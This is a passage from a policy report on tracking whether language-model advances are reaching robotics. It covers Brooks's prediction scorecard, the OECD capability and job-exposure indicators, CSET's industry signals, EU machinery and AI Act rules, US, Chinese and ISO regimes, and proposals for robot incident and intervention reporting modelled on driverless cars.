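Brooks has kept a longer record, starting on 1 January 2018, when he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that the predictions held up well and that, on the whole, he was slightly too optimistic.

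In summer 2026, Brooks graded two more of his robot predictions as correct, 18 months early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as washing and getting out of bed, or carry packages from a van to inside the front door. He reports that nobody has a solid demonstration of either. He also predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040.

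"No earlier than" predictions are easier to get right than they look. They are wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every invention would have an almost perfect record. Brooks's most informative predictions also have a latest date. He expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and LLMs became widely known in 2023. He admits that the timing was lucky and that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

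Brooks also judges whether his own predictions have come true. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the predicted event but rely on hidden human help. Waymo's cars, for example, carry passengers without a driver, but remote staff sometimes tell them what to do. The distinction is equally useful for teleoperated robots. It also lets Brooks treat as unresolved his prediction that driverless taxis would not take passengers between arbitrary places in a city before 2032, though many Waymo passengers would say it has already failed.

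Brooks's record is a crude test of convergence, because he set his dates for robot milestones without knowing about today's language models. If those models had transformed robotics, some milestones should have happened earlier than he thought possible. By his own grading, none had by mid-2026. This is only weak evidence against the strongest version of the one-development reading, because several of the dates are still ahead and helping someone out of bed requires safe, strong hardware as well as a good model.

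In a newer prediction, Brooks says the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. This will be harder to grade because he gives no task or success rate that would prove him wrong. He also has a stake in the argument, since his company, Robust AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, not humanoids.

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, another roboticist, who designed a set of challenges that robots beat within months, says he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six. He had not expected even a useful demonstration so soon. But he warns that making a robot reliable takes much longer than making a laboratory video. He notes that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024.

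## How governments and standards bodies track it

Besides forecasts of when robots will be able to do a job, governments need to know what robots can do now, who makes them and whom they injure. Different bodies rate AI's abilities, track the robot industry and collect safety evidence. Their records rarely name the model that controls a robot, so it is hard to tell whether progress in language models is reaching robots.

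### The OECD's five levels of ability

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They compare AI with people in nine areas, including language, vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence (carrying out tasks independently in the physical world). Each area has a five-level scale, and level 5 means full human ability. According to the OECD's overview, 32 experts wrote the chapters behind the scales and another 25 reviewed them.

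| Level | Typical manipulation task | Typical robotic intelligence task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Packing cereal boxes from known positions | Vacuuming a floor |
| 2 | Putting toy blocks from a table into a container | Picking fruit, or carrying supplies around a hospital |
| 3 | Setting a table for a meal | Doing both transport and cleaning in a hospital |
| 4 | Unloading a dishwasher | Cooking with whatever ingredients are available |
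| 5 | Helping a person dress | Assisting a disabled person at home |

A robot must do more than complete one of these tasks once to reach a level. On the manipulation scale, its level also depends on the range of movements, objects, surroundings and time limits it can handle. A robot that unloads one dishwasher in one laboratory would not be at level 4, because that level also requires it to work among clutter and partly hidden objects. Levels on the robotic intelligence scale depend on the complexity of the task and surroundings, the vagueness of the instructions, the uncertainty of the situation, and the social and ethical demands of the work.

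The OECD rated the best robots at level 2 on both scales and the best language models at about level 3 on the language scale. Factory arms, for example, did well at specific tasks in controlled settings but struggled when objects or their positions varied a lot.

The OECD finalised these ratings in November 2024 and calls the indicators a beta version. The ratings predate Gemini Robotics, GR00T N1 and the general models that began controlling robot arms in 2026. The language rating is also outdated, because the OECD's description of LLMs as weak at reasoning no longer fits the best models. As of June 2026, the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, had announced a new way to apply the scales to jobs but no new ratings.

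A new rating might not put robots at level 3. Figure's Helix 2.5 can put away toys in homes it has never seen, which is harder than moving blocks on a familiar table, but it cleared the whole room in only 40% of trials. The OECD counts an ability only if a system performs it accurately and consistently. Higher levels would be even harder to establish because the manipulation chapter identified 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels but no benchmark that covers level 4 or 5 comprehensively.

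### Could separate scales reveal convergence?

The OECD rates language and manipulation separately, so an observer could check whether the two ratings rise together, but this would be a weak test of convergence. The levels are so broad that robots could improve for years without moving up one. They also aren't evenly spaced, so a one-level gap between language and manipulation doesn't show how many years robots are behind.

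Another problem with the robotic intelligence scale is that it includes language, social interaction and problem-solving by design, so a better LLM could raise a delivery robot's level without making it better at handling parcels. The manipulation scale is more useful for measuring physical skill, although it also includes some planning.

The biggest problem is that each rating describes the best systems in one area, and the best systems in two areas may have nothing in common. Suppose that by 2028 language has reached level 4 and manipulation level 3. The ratings would be the same whether the best robots run on a general LLM, which would support the one-development reading, or learned mainly from videos of people's hands, which would not.

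The OECD could fix this by naming the systems behind each rating and the pretrained models those systems use. It already does something similar for social interaction, where it rates both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 but explains that AIBO has a body and a basic identity, while ChatGPT is better at solving social problems.

### From abilities to occupations

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares AI's levels in the nine areas with the levels each occupation requires to produce an "AI Capability Gap" index. A small gap means AI is already close to what the job demands, so the job is more exposed to change. Unless the OECD updated the ratings for the index, "current" AI means AI as of late 2024.

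Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative jobs have the smallest gap. Production jobs come next, followed by food preparation and serving, and then sales. Production and food work can be highly exposed even though robots are only at level 2, because a job that needs only simple, repetitive handling can have a small gap.

A single exposure total can hide the difference between language and physical work. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* notes that a data entry keyer and a warehouse worker could both be highly exposed, but to different technologies. In the simplified example below, the job requirements are invented, and AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in manipulation.

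| Job | Language needed | Manipulation needed | Total gap now | Total gap if language reaches level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen assistant | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The totals start out equal, but a better language model closes only the clerk's gap. If language AI and robotics are one development, the kitchen assistant's gap should start to close soon afterwards. Separate gaps for each area, updated every year, would therefore be a useful indicator, as long as the OECD didn't change its method at the same time. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, warns that exposure indices vary widely with the method. Earlier indices suggested that routine work was most at risk, while more recent ones point to jobs with more "brain work".

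The index also does not measure whether employers will buy the machines. The OECD does not present it as a forecast of job losses, because those depend on costs, regulation and how companies organise work.

### The industry signals CSET proposed

VerWey's February 2026 primer for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ends with several signals for policymakers who want to follow the industry itself. VerWey does not say how to measure them, so the third column below lists suggested measures.

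| Signal | What VerWey thinks it would show | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep releasing models openly | Whether their commitment lasts as robots become commercial products | Share of new robot models that anyone can download |
| Firms leave robotics or cut spending on it | They have met technical problems they cannot solve | Closures, cancelled projects and reported spending |
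| Robot hands become dexterous | Change is coming | Success with unfamiliar objects on a fixed test |
| Robot makers adopt standard components | Change is coming | Number of makers that buy the same part |
| New suppliers take business from established ones | Change is coming | Market shares for parts such as precision gears |

Open release is the most useful of these signals for judging convergence. Many VLAs start from a vision-language model that anyone can download, such as PaliGemma or Qwen3-VL. If developers stopped releasing such models and robots improved more slowly, this would show that robotics depended on them, whereas if robots improved at the same rate, the dependence would look weaker. An observer should also count the robots that rely on closed models, such as Astra and Gemini 4, because robotics could come to depend on a few companies' private models even while the number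 of open ones kept growing.

Spending cuts are harder to interpret. VerWey treats an exit as a clear sign of technical trouble, but a company may also leave because investors have lost interest, as many investors did in China in autumn 2026. A cut is stronger evidence about the technology if the company still has money and customers, or if several companies drop the same kind of robot while spending elsewhere stays steady.

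Better hands, standard parts and new suppliers would help robots under any of the three readings, but they could still provide a good test. When a much better hand goes on sale, researchers could check whether general models can use it immediately or developers must first collect new recordings.

VerWey also distinguishes "physical intelligence", which is enough to pick up, move and place things, from "dexterous intelligence", which includes inserting, threading and responding to force. The distinction matters most in aerospace and defence, where factories make small batches of many products and so have to set up their machines repeatedly. VerWey calls for policies to address the shortage of good touch sensors and real-world data. Governments could report progress on the two separately, because a rise in the number of robots that move boxes is weak evidence of progress on robots that can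 thread a cable.

### CSET's template and the missing data

VerWey's appendix offers a template for assessing any emerging technology:

1. Map the supply chain, including the tools and other technologies on which it depends.
2. Find out where the best research happens, using publications, citations, networks of co-authors, patents and investment.
3. Identify the leading companies, any sole suppliers and each country's reliance on imports.
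4. Assess the trends, including obstacles, likely customers, the pace of progress and what governments are doing.

The template suits its purpose of comparing countries. It is less useful for tracking change over time, because the last step has questions but no metrics.

The template also needs data that do not exist. According to VerWey, there are no robust datasets on the supply, production and consumption of robots, or on how intensively each country, industry and factory uses them. A few sources, such as the IFR and financial analysts, therefore have a disproportionate influence on the debate. Counts of humanoids for the first half of 2026, for example, differ widely. National statistics offices could help by adding questions to their business surveys about how many robots a company uses, how many hours the robots work and how many of them run a pretrained model.

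### AI in machinery under European law

Europe has the most detailed rules on AI in machines, but much of the system is not yet in operation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, gives the main dates.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machinery Directive (2006) | Applies until the new regulation replaces it |
| Machinery Regulation (2023) | Law, but replaces the directive only on 20 January 2027 |
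| Digital Omnibus on AI (2026) | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| New AI requirements for machinery | The European Commission must write them, and they must apply by 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would originally have applied its full rules for "high-risk" systems to AI in machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery to a different list, so that only a few of the Act's articles apply to it directly. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, Germany's commission on workplace safety and standards, says this amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

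The Commission must now add equivalent protections to the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the parts of the AI Act that the additions must reflect, including its rules on risk management, quality systems, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The AI Act's incident rule, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider to notify the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days after a death.

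The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have two months to object to the Commission's text and can extend this by another two. The Commission would have to send the text by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the August deadline. The draft will show whether robot makers have to name their models in incident reports.

### What a European regulator would see

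The Machinery Regulation already contains several record-keeping duties, most of which are set out in the Council of the EU's text. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery industry group CEMA, adds that a machine must store data each time its safety software makes a decision.

| Record or report | Who receives it | Would a new model show up? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file, kept for at least 10 years | National authorities, if they ask | Only if the file covers the new model and an authority asks |
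| Notice that an unlawful machine poses a risk | National authorities, immediately | Only if the model is part of the problem |
| Versions of safety software installed after sale, kept for five years | National authorities, if they ask | Yes, if the model is part of the safety software |
| Decisions made by safety software | Stored for checks on the machine | Perhaps, through changes in its decisions |
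| Known accidents and serious close calls | The Commission, from member states every five years | Not unless someone adds it to the report |

The five-yearly reports are too infrequent to track robot models. The first were due in mid-2025 and the next are due in mid-2030, a gap longer than the history of VLAs so far.

An authority can also demand source code or programming logic if it needs them to check that a machine is safe. This works well for conventional software, where an engineer can look for the rule that made an arm move. It is less useful for a VLA, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters, and the code that runs them may not change between versions.

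Replacing a robot's model would not necessarily require a new assessment. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. A routine update that gives a warehouse's humanoids a new VLA doesn't meet this definition because the manufacturer planned it, even if the robots now move quite differently.

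What the future AI rules cover depends partly on the meaning of "safety component". Suppose a household robot has one network that stops its arm when a person comes close, and a VLA that folds laundry. The first network is clearly a safety component. The VLA could count as one too, because the AI Act's new definition includes components whose failure endangers people, and a failing VLA could swing a heavy arm into someone. The Machinery Regulation's narrower definition would exclude most VLAs, because it covers only components that have a safety purpose, that companies sell separately and that the machine can work without.

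Under this part of the AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that must have an outside assessment, one of which is safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this includes a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. If it doesn't, many robots could fall outside the new rules.

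The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Gemini, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament updated in October 2026. When a robot uses such a model, one set of officials may therefore know about the model and another about the robot. Someone would have to connect the two sets of records to track convergence.

### Does the change leave workers unprotected?

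*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) argues that the omnibus leaves protections for workers uncertain until 2028. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. It keeps no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. They accept that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

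Critics are right that the AI-specific duties will arrive late, but the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply from January 2027. EUROGIP stresses that these requirements still apply even though no harmonised standards for AI in machinery exist yet. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) describes the omnibus as changing how authorities assess AI-enabled machinery rather than immediately adding new duties. If CEMA's account of the storage requirement is right, a new forklift would have to record its safety software's braking decisions, which would answer part of the objection. But the driver might have no right to see the record, and it may not explain why the network made a decision.

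### The United States, China and ISO

American law has mostly treated robots as ordinary workplace equipment or consumer products. Employers must report a worker's death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay within 24 hours. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if they learn that a product may have a seriously hazardous defect. These rules cover many robot accidents, but they do not require a company to name the AI model that controlled the robot.

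Other federal action has focused on supply. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. The investigation can produce data on factories and imports, but not on accidents or on what robots have learned from language models. VerWey cites a memo on a national robotics strategy from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, but the memo is a proposal and imposes no requirements.

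China's industry ministry issued guidance on humanoid robots in 2023, with goals for 2025 and 2027 that included mass production and a secure supply chain. The guidance directs investment but does not require factories to report accidents. In late 2025 the ministry set up a committee to develop standards for humanoids and embodied AI. Common standards could make different companies' tests easier to compare, but they would help track convergence only if the test reports also listed the model and any robot data used to adapt it.

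ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In 2025, ISO revised its safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. It has also been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. These robots need different rules because cutting the power, which usually makes a fixed arm safer, can make a humanoid fall on someone.

Manufacturers that follow these standards document their risks and safety tests, but they do not send accident reports to ISO. A new model that affects a safety function should lead to a new risk assessment. A customer or inspector might see that assessment, but the public generally would not.

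### What driverless cars can teach

Authorities know much more about how driverless cars behave after sale. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to send the approving authorities certain data from vehicles in use. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The reports include details such as the vehicle, the place, any injuries and the version of the driving software.

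Judging whether a car is safe requires its mileage as well as its crash reports. A company with 20 crashes could be much safer than one with five if its cars drove much further. Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver, so researchers can calculate a crash rate and compare it with the rate for people driving in the same areas. This is a better record than any robot company has published, although Waymo provides the mileage voluntarily and has an interest in the result.

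A similar record for general-purpose robots would need more detail, because an hour of dancing carries very different risks from an hour of lifting patients.

| | Driverless car | General robot |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Miles without a human driver | Hours of autonomous work, with hours near people counted separately |
| Event | Crash and its severity | Injury, damage or serious close call |
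| Situation | Road, speed and weather | Task, place and people nearby |
| Control | Whether the driving system was on | Robot's own model, remote operator or person on site |
| Software | Version of the driving system | Version and supplier of the planner, VLA and balance controller |
| Changes | Software updates | Date of each new model, and any robot data used to adapt it |

Robots would need many hours of work to produce a useful safety record. Suppose that people doing a certain warehouse job suffer one injury per 40,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that robots cause injuries less often, a company would need about 120,000 robot-hours without an injury. At the rate of Figure's trial at BMW, which logged about 1,250 hours in 11 months, that would take 88 years. A fleet of 100 robots working 16 hours a day each could do it in 75 days.

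The same record could be used to test for convergence much sooner, because robots need help far more often than they injure people. A hypothetical trial could start with 200 identical robots that each need help once every five hours. For a month, 100 of them would use a newer general model as their planner, while the rest would keep the old one. Each group would work 48,000 hours.

| | Interventions | Rate per hour |
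|---|---|---|
| Old model | 9,600 | 0.20 |
| New model | 5,760 | 0.12 |

If robots were chosen at random to receive the new model and did the same jobs as the robots without it, the 40% fall would be strong evidence that a better general model had improved the robots. The cause would be less certain if the developer had also trained the new model on recordings from the warehouse, so the record should include any robot data used to adapt the model.

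### Cost, secrecy and definitions

Regulators could limit the cost of another reporting system, which manufacturers could object to, by asking small companies for quarterly totals and requiring full reports only for serious incidents. Most advanced robots already run software that could count their hours and record their model versions. Adding a few fields to a log costs much less than assessing the same product under two laws. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology trade association, estimates that avoiding this double assessment through the machinery amendment would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year.

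A stronger objection is that a list of model versions would show competitors which suppliers a company uses and how often it updates its robots. Companies filing American crash reports have been able to ask the regulator to withhold the software version and the description of the crash. When these are withheld, the public can count crashes but cannot tell whether an update made the cars safer. A regulator could instead keep the real names private and publish codes, so that outsiders could see that a fleet had moved from model A to model B. If each general model had the same code at every company, outsiders could also see how many robots depended on it, although competitors might guess the identity of the most popular ones.

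Definitions may be the hardest problem. The IFR and euRobotics disagree on whether a driverless car is a robot, and companies could disagree even more about what counts as an intervention. An operator who corrects a robot's grip has intervened, but one who tells it which shelf to clear next may only be giving an instruction. Regulators could start before settling every such case. They could first cover machines that move near people under the control of a learned model, and count injuries, emergency stops and periods of remote control, which are fairly easy to recognise. If they later changed a definition, they could publish counts under both the old and new versions for a year, so that readers could tell how much of any change was due to the new definition.
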